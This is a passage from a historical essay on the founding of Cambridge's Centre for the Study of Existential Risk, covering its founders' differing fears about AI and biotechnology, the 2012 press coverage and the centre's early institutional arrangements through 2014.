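Price also gave a two-part answer to people who thought machines could never match the brain. In the first part, which he called "the blow to the head", he argued that whatever makes humans intelligent is mostly inside their skulls, where scientists can examine it, and that once they understand it they will know in principle how to reproduce it. He granted that biology might already have reached some maximum, or that the brain might be too hard to understand for the foreseeable future, but asked whether his opponents would bet their grandchildren on either possibility.

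"The blow from below" challenged critics to say how far AI could progress through the levels of intelligence that biology has produced, such as that of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they set the limit, they had to name what biology did next that no machine could possibly do. Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

The challenge to name an impossible step works well against people who say "never". It works less well against those who say "not for a very long time", who may be unable to name an impossible step and still expect many slow ones. Price wrote that he saw no good reason to believe machines would fail to get there on "time scales we could reasonably care about". Neither blow supports that claim about timing. In 2013 it rested on trends in computing and on his choice of who should bear the burden of proof, although AI's progress since then has supported his view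 much more than the views of the people he was answering.

### Where the founders differed

Tallinn was the most worried about AI. He had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to humans, and he feared that it would wipe them out, according to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post by someone who heard him at a conference in Copenhagen.

As a donor, Tallinn also looked for the cause where his own efforts would make the largest difference. In *Existential Risk*, he describes himself as a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. He considered inequality and global warming important, but did not think he could change much there.

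Price had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, but he thought humans were approaching one of the most important moments in their history. He reported meeting a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria most and found the risk from AI rather far-fetched. Price concluded from such conversations that serious people agreed these subjects were neglected but disagreed about which was most dangerous.

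When io9 asked Rees to rank the technologies in 2012, he said it would be premature. But his 2014 paper is much more concrete about biology than about AI. He noted that computers still could not match a three-year-old at telling a dog from a cat, and he discussed superhuman machines mainly as a possibility for later in the century.

Biotechnology worried Rees because it lets a few people do great harm without the large, conspicuous facilities that a nuclear weapon requires. He expected that millions of people would soon be able to misuse it, whether by accident ("bioerror") or in an attack ("bioterror"). He thought terrorist groups with definite political aims were unlikely to release a virus, since they could not predict whom it would kill, but that this would not deter a fanatic who believed the planet had too many people.

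He also did not expect regulation to solve the problem. In the 1970s biologists had agreed to hold off on certain genetic experiments, but the field had since become larger, more international and more commercial. He expected worldwide rules to work about as well as the drug laws had.

Most of these dangers do not fit the centre's name. Rees wrote that the events he had described might be catastrophic but were "strictly speaking not 'existential'", because they would not kill everyone. His well-known 50/50 odds for this century also seem to have been about something milder than extinction, although io9 presented them as humanity's chance of survival. When the site asked whether the odds had changed, he said they were about the same and spoke of an event that would "significantly set back civilization".

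Price later agreed that many biological risks could kill millions without threatening the species. He told Sergay that finding an existential one meant imagining the very worst cases, such as a virus that attacks every species of grass. He also did not want the centre's researchers to draw a sharp line between existential and catastrophic risks, because people who ought to work together had interests on both sides of it. This left room for Rees's concerns but made the centre's subject vaguer.

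### The bet on a biological catastrophe

Rees first wrote about his fears in 2002, and he bet on the website Long Bets that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) is the two men's joint account of the bet.

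Pinker argued that any extreme and specific event that has never happened before is unlikely. He said that few people want senseless destruction, and even fewer have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought that public debate favours pessimists because they seem responsible, while optimists seem naive.

Covid-19 then easily passed the threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, but Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence.

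*Wuhan wager* (Ridley, 2024) gives the fullest account of how Rees and Pinker settled their bet. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not to have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks a leak is the likely explanation, found no agency on the list that had done so or seemed likely to. In *Betting men*, a letter published shortly before the deadline, Pinker (2024) explained that they had borrowed the criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus. He wrote of "my winning the bet" but accepted that this did not resolve the scientific question.

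The result is poor evidence against Rees's forecast. Both men told Ridley that they leaned towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. So Pinker won under the agreed rule even though he thought the event Rees had predicted had probably happened.

The bet also shows that the founders' definition can be hard to apply. Four years after Covid-19 killed millions of people, two well-informed and friendly opponents could not establish whether it was "our fault". Preparations such as faster vaccines would help in either case, which is a reason not to separate natural from technological pandemics too strictly.

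### The seat belt

Price ended his January 2013 essay by comparing caution about catastrophic risk to wearing a seat belt, a comparison he credited to Tallinn. Most people agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help, or might occasionally make things worse. People who leave it off usually do so because they are optimists, think caution is uncool or, in the case of some English people, don't want to hurt the driver's feelings. Price suspected that similar motives kept people from thinking about catastrophic risk.

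The seat belt comparison explains how Tallinn, Rees and Price could support one centre despite their different fears. Passengers can all wear seat belts without agreeing on how likely a crash is or what the car might hit. Similarly, Tallinn could expect disaster from AI, Rees could expect it from a virus, and Price could doubt that things were as bad as Tallinn feared. All three could still think that funding a few researchers was a cheap precaution.

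A seat belt protects its wearer in many kinds of crash, but research on AI does little to stop a virus. Once the centre had money, somebody would have to decide how to divide it among different risks, and the comparison with seat belts doesn't help with that decision.

The seat-belt comparison also assumes that a research centre reduces risk at all, which was the claim that most needed proof. Engineers can test belts, and governments can count deaths with and without them, but nobody can compare worlds with and without CSER. Price wrote that the founders wanted gifted people to "shift some probability from the bad side to the good", but he did not explain how their work would do so. Rees was more definite, saying that the centre would compile a fuller register of existential risks and assess how to make society more resilient to the credible ones.

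Research can also do harm. In their 2021 article, Rees and Pinker discuss a Canadian team that rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that others could build smallpox. Some scientists thought the team should never have published its results. A centre that studies how civilisation could be destroyed faces the same problem, because publishing its findings could help someone do harm.

Even accurate and harmless findings protect people only if governments, companies and other scientists act on them. Rees, who called himself a technological optimist and a political pessimist, had little confidence that they would. Although scientists had been studying climate change for decades, he guessed in 2014 that political efforts to replace fossil fuels would remain "torpid" for another 20 years.

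## The November 2012 announcement and the press

On Sunday 25 November 2012, the University of Cambridge published a press release titled "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". By the next day, Google News listed 119 sources for the story. Few people outside the field had heard of the founders' plan before then, and many first read about it next to a picture of a killer robot.

### A proposal with founders and a website

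The University of Cambridge announced only a proposal. It wrote that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had "come together to propose a new centre" and formed an alliance "aiming to establish CSER". It did not mention an opening date, a director, a host department or funding.

Other parts of the release made the centre sound further along. The university called Price one of "CSER's three founders", gave CSER's web address, and said that leading people in science, policy, law, risk and computing were signing up as advisers.

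The release was also mostly about AI. It opened with Good's ultra-intelligent machine, although its list of risks named biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change before adding "even artificial intelligence". The university quoted only Price directly. It described Rees as the writer of two books on catastrophic risk but did not mention his particular fear of biotechnology. It also brought up science fiction before any journalist did, mentioning near the start that Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

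### From a "flakey concern" to a robot uprising

The Associated Press, an American news agency, published Hui's (2012) *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* the same day. Hui described the centre as "proposed" and mentioned HAL, the dangerous computer in Kubrick's film. She also reported that the university planned to launch the centre in 2013, a date the release did not include. Price told the agency that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern", but that nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive, so "dismissing the concerns is dangerous".

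That remark changed as it travelled. In the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, scientists had said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had not mentioned an uprising in the passage that Hui quoted. The BBC illustrated its story with a still from *The Terminator* and explained Skynet, the military computer system that turns on humanity in those films. Oddly, it left AI out of its list of the dangers that the centre would study, which were biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. (The BBC credited Price's comments to another agency, AFP, although some of the same sentences appear in Hui's story. He may have talked to both agencies, or somebody may have confused them.)

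Two days after the release, the technology news site SiliconANGLE published *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess “Terminator” Threat* (2012), which attributed to Price himself a warning against dismissing a robot uprising. It also repeated the BBC's list of four dangers, which omitted AI, and called them the "four greatest threats" to humanity. *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk warned lest humanity become*, a single undated sentence in the American magazine Harper's, says the centre warned people not to grow complacent about a robot uprising. The centre had no staff, and the reported warning originated in a philosopher's remark about uncertainty.

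The similar wording suggests that some outlets worked from the BBC's story rather than the release. TNW's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) did so openly. A post about the headlines on the Oxford ethics blog Practical Ethics described this kind of copying as a normal part of how such stories spread, with each round distorting them further.

Not all of the coverage was like this. The technology site The Register ran the headline "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES", but correctly wrote in its opening sentence, which betterthanwell copied to LessWrong, that the founders "want to set up" a centre. Coghlan (2012) quoted Rees in the *New Scientist* article *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, and gave robots no more room than nuclear war, plagues designed in laboratories and climate change. Rees wrote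 *The Guardian*'s piece himself. A LessWrong reader found it short and clear, and noted that it said more about other risks than about AI and mentioned *The Terminator* only in the header.

Several of these stories mentioned nuclear war, which the founders' statement had left out. Rees was probably the source, since he named it first when asked about the centre on an American radio programme.

### Which outlets reported a centre that already existed

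Several outlets, including the Associated Press, The Register and *New Scientist*, correctly reported that the centre was still only planned. The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?* said Price was "planning to launch" a research centre, and Techdirt's *Cambridge Proposes New Centre To Study Ways Technology May Make Humans Extinct* (2012) called it a proposal in its title. *The end of the world is nigh* (2012), posted on the discussion site MetaFilter on the day of the release, noted that the founders had yet to develop a prospectus.

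A second group of reports treated the opening as settled. The BBC wrote that the centre "will study" the risks and would launch the next year, "survival of the human race permitting". Fox News reported in *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* that the university "is to open" a centre for "Terminator studies", and The Mancunion, a student newspaper in Manchester, used the same nickname in *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*. In *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*, for the trade publication IT Pro, Millman called the centre "proposed" but also reported that it "will open on campus next year".

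Others wrote as if it was already there:

- SiliconANGLE described "a new academic center" that was setting about its work, although it added that the official launch was still a year off.
- A French report, which survives in translation on the centre's own site as CSER's *La destruction de l'humanité par la technologie*, declared the destruction of humanity by technology "now a university discipline".
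- Gwynne Dyer's column *Existential risks*, in the Turkish newspaper *Hürriyet Daily News*, had Rees and Price setting up a foundation with money from Tallinn.

The press was only partly to blame for the confusion. According to Hui, the 2013 date came from the university, and journalists could reasonably assume that a launch planned at Cambridge was already funded.

### Counting Terminators

One LessWrong reader went through the 16 news stories linked in betterthanwell's post and found that eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned the films in their text. HAL was the next most common reference. Only the *New Scientist* story had no *Terminator* picture and no mention of either HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger, who plays the Terminator.

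This was an informal sample of 16 stories picked by a forum user, who may well have linked to more stories with robot pictures because they were amusing. The stories were fewer than one in seven of the sources on Google News, and nobody seems to have repeated the count. We therefore can't tell from these figures what share of all the coverage used the films, though other evidence points the same way. National Public Radio in the United States gave the story about 30 seconds, including a clip of the Terminator's "Hasta la vista, baby". The WNYC Studios interview with Rees opened with a clip from the first film. When the presenter, Brooke Gladstone, told him that the media love stories about imminent destruction, he agreed that robots and the Terminator had given this one "all the ingredients of a good story".

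People on LessWrong disagreed about how much harm the films did. One complained that journalists confused two ideas: a humanoid robot that hunts people, which he found wholly implausible, and a computer system that launches every nuclear weapon, which he thought "not completely far-fetched". Another saw the Terminator as a starting point. His conversations about existential risk tended to move from there through drones and Skynet to AI in general, and people stopped wherever they felt comfortable. That may work in conversation, where somebody can suggest the next step, but a newspaper reader who stops at the picture has nobody to do so.

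### The complaint about The Sunday Times

Bryan Appleyard made the most specific complaint that week, in an article for *The Sunday Times*, and it was about the centre's allies in California. He had interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (soon to become MIRI) and found him simplistic about morality. According to Appleyard, Yudkowsky had said "You would not kill a baby", implying that such a norm would be easy to program into a machine. Appleyard objected that SS officers had killed babies, because Nazism had changed the society they came from, and that machines would depart much further from human norms.

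The institute answered on 26 November. MIRI's *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite of what* (2012) points out that its researchers had argued for a decade that programming moral rules directly would not work, because human values are more complicated than people realise. Appleyard had also praised the Cambridge group for a "much more sophisticated grasp" of the issues, citing Price's remark that human minds occupy one tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky had made the same point, with the same image, in a paper he wrote in 2005. The institute told Appleyard about the mistake, and he denied having made one.

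The institute was clearly right about its own general position, and it could quote its earlier publications. What Yudkowsky said in the interview is less certain. Appleyard read the sentence about the baby as a claim that the norm would be easy to program, but it doesn't contain that claim, and there is no transcript to check the sentence against. The error flattered CSER by making the newcomers look wiser than the people some of their ideas had come from. It was also awkward, because CSER depended on the goodwill of such a small field.

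### What existed that week

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh commented under betterthanwell's post that CSER had no employees and did not yet exist in practice. He said this was why it had not published anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still at FHI and was writing for himself, with no official role at CSER, but he was in touch with the founders.

He also attributed the coverage to a "deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign" that had run over the previous week and that he believed was over. He is the only source for this claim, but the dates are consistent with it. Appleyard had already interviewed both Price and Yudkowsky for an article that was in print by the day after the release, so somebody must have talked to journalists beforehand. The founders' reasons for choosing that moment are unclear. They needed money, and publicity can attract donors, but none of them seems to have given that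 as the reason.

In the WNYC interview, Gladstone introduced Rees as the cofounder of a "new research center". Rees said he hoped for enough funding for a centre whose staff could spend much of their time on these risks, "rather than leaving it just to a few professors like myself". His answer implied that no such centre existed yet.

### What the publicity gained and cost

The clearest gain was attention. betterthanwell noted that FHI and the Singularity Institute rarely got this much, and joked that the number of people who had heard the term "existential risk" must have doubled a few times that day. Nobody measured the audience, but a story carried by the BBC and the main news agencies reached more people than a web page and a LessWrong thread had in the spring. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was unimpressed by the *Sunday Times* piece, thought that "even the term getting out there is a positive"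 and wrote that FHI planned to support the new centre. Rees told Gladstone that a big article in a British newspaper had brought a "generally positive response", which amazed him.

The coverage also brought in sympathisers. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, an August 2013 post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), describes considerable interest among readers concerned with humanity's future. It is less clear whether the publicity brought in advisers. The founders' list was much longer by December than in June, but the university said on the day of the release that advisers were already signing up, so at least some joined before the headlines.

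The link with science fiction counts against this. Practical Ethics explains why the link might matter by describing a "silliness heuristic". People cannot examine every claim they meet, so they dismiss those that look silly on the surface, and anything associated with a silly thing starts to look silly too. A reader who sees a red-eyed robot may dismiss the whole subject as entertainment, however carefully the researchers explain that they fear something else. According to the blog, education and status offer little protection, and important people may worry more than most about looking foolish. If that is right, the pictures could have influenced the academics and grant panels that the centre would need.

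Some writers did react this way. An English professor who studies superheroes wrote the centre an open letter in The Hooded Utilitarian, *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, congratulating its founders on being willing to look sillier than he did. Maclean's titled its article *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, though one of the three had helped build Skype. Techdirt, by contrast, considered the founders level-headed and wrote that they "aren't exactly luddites".

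The association predated these headlines, however. Price recalls in a later memoir, *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024), that months earlier some staff at the Centre for Science and Policy had worried that Tallinn's topic was too "way out" for their lecture series. Nobody involved seems to have named a funder or researcher who was put off by the Terminator pictures, so the damage is plausible but inferred.

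It's also not obvious that the founders had a better option. The Practical Ethics blog considers several ways to avoid looking silly. Researchers can choose a title so bland that journalists will ignore it, but then officials and funders may ignore them too. They can play down everything radical in their work, but then they lose the reason for doing it. Or they can build trust slowly, one sensible claim at a time, which may take a lifetime. The founders instead relied on Cambridge's name to make the subject respectable. That can work. Price describes how major laboratories found it easier to work openly on cold fusion, a field most physicists had written off, once Google had funded a study of it, even though the results were mainly negative. But in November 2012 Cambridge's prestige also helped make the subject funny. As the blog points out, "staid old Cambridge looking at wild future threats"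 is a good story because of the contrast.

Judging by the sources, the clearest drawback of the announcement was the expectation it created. By August 2013 enough people were asking what had become of the centre that its supporters posted the update on the forum, where they conceded that the announcement came before there was a physical centre or any long-term funding. A year later, *The Guardian* ran a long article on the founders, which LessWrong users discussed in *[LINK] Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then at CSER, was unhappy that editors had cut the qualifications from the disaster scenarios he had supplied, and he and his colleagues were considering whether to accept only media work that they could write or check themselves. The newspaper also reported, 21 months after the press release, that the centre would get "properly up and running next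 month".

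## Finding a place in the university, 2013 to 2014

When the University of Cambridge announced the plan for CSER in November 2012, it named no host. The founders took nine months to find one and nearly two years to appoint an executive director. The university accepted the centre gradually, through separate arrangements for a host, a manager, links to government and the support of senior academics. It provided no money through any of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that people wrongly expect a university to fund a centre because its founders are famous.

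### A host in the humanities

In August 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host CSER and provide logistical support. He considered this the step that made the centre official.

The practical help was small. The best evidence for it comes from Nick Beckstead, an FHI researcher who questioned Ó hÉigeartaigh about both organisations. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) reports that one CRASSH administrator gave CSER a small portion of their time. Tallinn's seed funding was also paying for some administrative support at Cambridge, so even this help may not have been free. The centre did not gain a visible home either, and in April 2015 Hebden still described it as a network of people rather than a physical place.

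CSER's formal approval is harder to trace. When Cambridge creates a department, its General Board, which oversees academic policy, publishes a report that members of the university can debate. The Cambridge University Reporter (2025), the university's official journal, covers one such debate about a new Department of Public Policy. No similar report on CSER has come to light. A small project inside an existing institute may not have needed one, and CRASSH or a university committee could have approved it without publishing anything. The centre's status is clearer by 2021, when the university's submission to the national research assessment listed CSER and a later sister centre as a unit alongside the Faculty of Philosophy and the Department of History and Philosophy of Science.

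Neither Price nor Simon Goldhill, the classicist who directed CRASSH, seems to have explained publicly why a humanities institute took in a centre on technological risk. A likely reason is that few other parts of Cambridge had a purpose so well suited to a mixture of philosophy, biology and computing. CRASSH has existed since 2001 to create dialogue across the university's departments and faculties, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a directory of British research centres.

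The alternatives also had drawbacks. Price's Faculty of Philosophy was an obvious candidate, but FHI, where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked, had found it hard to hire people from other disciplines through Oxford's philosophy faculty. The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) had hosted Tallinn's lecture in 2012, but it exists to connect researchers with policymakers, and some of its staff had been uneasy about the topic. Besides, CSER was planning lectures, workshops and grant applications, so it needed an administrator and a meeting room more than a laboratory.

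Price came closest to explaining the arrangement in *A Fair Go*, the University of Cambridge's profile marking his retirement. He said that Cambridge's rich intellectual environment, where ideas cross between fields, had made his two centres possible. He did not mention CRASSH. The arrangement evidently worked well enough to continue, because CRASSH and CSER both played "pivotal roles" in a later £10 million bid for a centre on AI, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*.

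CRASSH could not offer a route into government. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, which he posted on LessWrong, that CSaP had agreed to help with this and to consider holding joint events. He later told Sergay that CSaP runs fellowships in which policymakers and company leaders meet academics one to one, and that these meetings tend to lead to workshops. In March 2015 he spoke at a CSaP workshop on AI for policy leaders, so CSaP did provide at least some of the promised help.

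### Who did the work

All three founders had other full-time jobs. Price gave his inaugural lecture as Bertrand Russell Professor, on Russell's view of causation, in the same month as CSER's press launch. When he retired, his one regret was that CSER and its later sister centre had drawn him away from philosophy and his faculty.

A LessWrong reader complained in 2013 that the organisers of such projects spend their effort on raising funds when they could give their own money and time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were giving both. Price and Rees were contacting possible advisers, negotiating with the university, meeting funders and writing applications. Tallinn was helping to design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this generous but a poor use of Tallinn's time, and meant to keep such work to a minimum. He preferred the founders to make connections that he could not, while he and people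 like him handled email and bureaucracy.

He had a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin and had come to Oxford in September 2011 to manage a research programme that Bostrom directed alongside FHI. In August 2013 he became CSER's acting manager for what he expected to be six to 12 months. CSER paid FHI for a fraction of his time, and FHI could use the money to hire part-time cover.

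In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that he was increasing his time at CSER from 30 to 80 per cent. He would spend four days a week in Cambridge and one on FHI work. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he dates his appointment as executive director from October 2014 and the end of his FHI post from April 2015.

Hebden dates his arrival earlier, to November 2012. That can't refer to a formal post, since he had no official role at CSER at the end of that month. But he was working on a joint grant application with the Cambridge founders by January 2013, so he could have become informally involved around November.

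Until spring 2014, the centre's only manager worked on it for about a day and a half a week. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that he had more opportunities than time to pursue them, and that he wanted an assistant. The centre also had no full-time director, and he thought the right person might be hard to find. Price was to direct it for the first three years, once there was money for research.

### Why FHI lent its manager

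After the November 2012 announcement, Price suggested to FHI that the two groups apply for research money together. FHI's response was generous, considering that the groups would compete for the same sort of researchers and the same few donors. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that FHI gave establishing CSER the highest priority because the research would be valuable, a high-profile centre at Cambridge would improve the whole field's reputation, and people of Rees's and Price's standing could influence policy and public opinion.

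FHI also stood to gain directly, because the joint application to the European Research Council was meant to support work by researchers at both groups. Competition for staff was not much of a worry. About 18 months before the interview with Beckstead, FHI had advertised one position and found four people it wanted to hire, but could afford only one. It hired another of them a year later. The field had more good candidates than jobs, so a second employer could keep people in it who might otherwise leave.

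The loan still took staff time from FHI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh considered short of people to do the kind of work he was now doing for Cambridge. FHI had two project managers, half of an administrator's time and half of a personal assistant's to support 16 researchers, associates and regular collaborators. It had recently found two very good candidates for project management but could hire only one.

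In his notes, Beckstead counts the creation of the Cambridge centre and a similar one at MIT among the results of FHI's work to make the field legitimate. He worked for FHI and warned readers that he might be biased in its favour. His claim is fair with regard to FHI's practical help, but the idea of a Cambridge centre came from Price, Tallinn and Rees, and Rees had published his book on the subject two years before FHI existed.

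Luke Muehlhauser, of MIRI in California, also helped. In 2012 he had doubted that a university centre would produce much useful work, but he gave Ó hÉigeartaigh advice and offered to direct some of MIRI's volunteers to CSER's tasks. One LessWrong reader looked forward to competition between "the greatest university in the world and another university". Ó hÉigeartaigh joked in reply that he had ties to both universities and no longer knew whom to support at water polo and tiddlywinks.

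### The advisory board

The founders' first list, in June 2012, had eight advisers. By March 2014 there were 26 supporters, according to Whitehead's *South China Morning Post* article, *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. The best known was the physicist Stephen Hawking. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in August 2013 that David Spiegelhalter, George Church and David Chalmers had joined, but all three had been on the first list.

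The newer advisers included the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and the zoologist Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. The entrepreneur Elon Musk was also an adviser by September 2014, according to the University of Auckland blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots*. The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon* (2014), a reprint of a *New Statesman* article, also lists the ethicist Peter Singer.

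The expansion also filled a gap in the first list, which had included nobody from computer science. An undated copy of a longer list, in an influenza discussion forum thread titled *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, includes Dana Scott, a computer scientist of Carnegie Mellon University, and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that finding more influential advisers and contacts was the centre's second priority, after money. He wanted CSER to be "powerful" both academically and politically, so that its research could change policy. Price described a different aim to Hebden, which was to stop the subject looking flaky. Hawking was more useful for Price's aim, but Robert May suited the political one very well because he knew from experience how a government takes scientific advice.

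A few advisers gave CSER practical help. Dasgupta led the joint application with Price, Rees and Bostrom. Bostrom directed the institute that supplied CSER's manager. CSaP, which David Cleevely had founded, helped with policy contacts. Some advisers also took part in a workshop in September 2014. There is no record of Hawking or Musk doing anything comparable in these years.

### Events without researchers

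The centre had no researchers at the time, but it could still hold events. Price, Rees and Tallinn gave a joint lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", in Cambridge's Lady Mitchell Hall on 26 February 2014. Whitehead calls it the centre's first public lecture. CRASSH (2014) listed it as free and open to all. It was scheduled to last 75 minutes, but the university's recording is 87 minutes long. There seems to be no record of how many people came.

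In the announcement, the founders said they wanted to apply "a fraction of humanity's talents" to long-term survival, a broader goal than in 2012, when they had asked for a fraction of Cambridge's.

Price advertised the lecture to the university's philosophers as a joint event with the Cambridge branches of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, two organisations in the effective altruism movement. Members of Giving What We Can pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours encourages people to use their careers and money where they do the most good. These were useful partners for a centre that would soon need young researchers, because their members were already deciding what to do with their lives on that basis.

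The workshops were for smaller and more senior groups. In April 2014 Rees was organising two, where leading scientists and policymakers would discuss existential risks from emerging technologies. It is unclear whether both took place. One may have been the one-day meeting in September 2014 that Ó hÉigeartaigh lists among the events he organised. It brought CSER's advisers together with German policymakers and the heads of Germany's main research networks to discuss AI, biotechnology, policy responses and "horizon-scanning", the systematic search for early signs of new developments. The meeting was titled "Extreme Technological Risks", similar to the term CSER adopted in 2015 for catastrophic risks from new technologies.

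Hebden traces the September meeting to the German government's scientific attaché rather than to Rees. The attaché had approached CSER in October 2013, two months after it found a host. By her account, the meeting led to two more workshops, one on managing risk in biotechnology and another, in December 2014, on research into how influenza spreads. She writes that Volkswagen hosted the second, presumably meaning the Volkswagen Foundation, which funds research, not the car maker.

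The first of these follow-ups seems to be a closed UK-German workshop that the British Foreign Office held in October 2014, where Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke about foresight in biotechnology. Planning had probably begun before the September meeting, since a month is very little time to arrange an intergovernmental workshop. Even so, the centre was now taking part in discussions between two governments, though it had no research staff.

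Price also led a workshop at Arizona State University, "Towards A New Science of Existential Risk", as part of a larger conference. CSER, which co-sponsored it, gives the dates as 6 to 8 February but no year. The participants were to consider what sort of science could make sense of existential threats, and what political role university scientists play when they discuss them in public. Nobody at CSER was yet researching these threats full-time.

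Early in 2015, before its first researchers arrived, CSER opened a monthly seminar series with a debate about experiments that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argued that the experiments were too dangerous because an accidental release, though unlikely, could start a pandemic that killed more than a billion people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths, he estimated that one year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths.

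Lipsitch told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his estimate were a thousand times too high. The true figure would then be about two expected deaths per laboratory each year. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who co-wrote one of the original studies, replied that the world could not do without the research. It shows which mutations matter and how well vaccines would work against them, which helps governments decide whether to spend millions on stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry.

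The two men were partly answering different questions. Lipsitch had put a number on the harm, whereas Smith described a benefit that is much harder to measure. Even if Lipsitch's figure were right, the experiments could be justified if they saved more lives than they put at risk, but Hebden reports no estimate from Smith of how many lives they would save. CSER had nobody on its staff who could take the comparison further, but it did get two leading experts who disagreed into the same room.

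### How far prestige could replace research

In November 2012 Price had told the Associated Press that he wanted to push these risks "forward in the respectable scientific community". Gizmodo repeated the phrase and wondered whether he and his colleagues would be taken seriously. Some journalists did not take them seriously. Brooks (2012), in *Waiting for the end of the world*, joked that Cambridge had started its project late, since Mayan prophecies set the end of the world for December 2012, and called Rees a "noted doom-monger". The University of Cambridge's own page for donors, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, begins by comparing the three founders to the opening of a joke, then says that the centre is "no laughing matter".

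Bostrom told The New Republic that serious researchers may avoid the field because they fear being mistaken for crackpots or associated with them. He also suggested that a university with a more marginal reputation might have been less confident about funding work as radical as FHI's. Cambridge took a smaller risk than Oxford because it let CSER use its name but did not fund it.

If Bostrom is right about what deters researchers, a board of famous scientists is a sensible remedy. A young biologist who joins a centre that Hawking and May support has less need to justify the choice to colleagues. But the board's fame is poor evidence about the risks. Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special knowledge of viruses or AI, and a sceptic looking for the centre's research would have found very little.

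By the end of 2014 CSER had published hardly anything beyond its founders' essays. The main exception was a short case study, "Policy, Decision-Making and Existential Risk", which Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the 2014 annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. Two Oxford researchers wrote the report's chapter on existential risk, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014). The report's editors noted that its contributions did not represent government policy, so the case study shows that CSER had access to government but not that the government agreed with it.

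The founders' and advisers' reputations helped CSER find a host, attract press interest and get meetings with officials. They also made the centre look more complete than it was. In September 2014, the *New Statesman*'s reporter wrote about going for a drink with "a few CSER researchers", although CSER's *About us* dates the arrival of its first postdocs to September 2015.

In 2015 Price went further, telling Hebden that attitudes to AI risk had changed greatly in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". Several leading figures in AI had indeed begun to voice concern in public, but CSER's influence on this change cannot be separated from other causes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, is at least as good an explanation.

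Reputation was less useful with people whose job was to judge research. Ó hÉigeartaigh said one application failed partly because it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a "traditional" academic discipline. He later told Sergay that many people like the idea of interdisciplinary work, but that it has never really taken hold in the traditional research system. A famous physicist's support does little to answer doubts about interdisciplinary work, which are different from doubts about science fiction.

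The centre never fully resolved doubts about whether existential risk was a respectable academic subject. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) still listed raising the subject's "reputability" among the centre's aims. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and urged people to discuss present harms instead.

In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Price and Matthew Connelly, who was by then CSER's director, objected that people can worry about both. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and they treated that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. They wrote that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have shown that the risk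 was so low.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to rule the risk out. But hardly any imagined catastrophe from a new technology can be ruled out to a standard of one in 10 million, so people still need some way to decide which warnings deserve attention. Price and Connelly relied on the standing of those giving the warning, who included leading AI scientists and were "not fringe figures". That is better evidence than the 2014 advisory board could offer, because these scientists knew the technology at first hand.

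In 2014 the more immediate worry was that the famous supporters might lose interest. Beckstead asked whether CSER had to get going to keep them. Ó hÉigeartaigh said yes, but they knew it would take time. He said workshops, conferences and lectures should help in the meantime, and he thought funding for a full-time director and a few postdocs would probably be enough.

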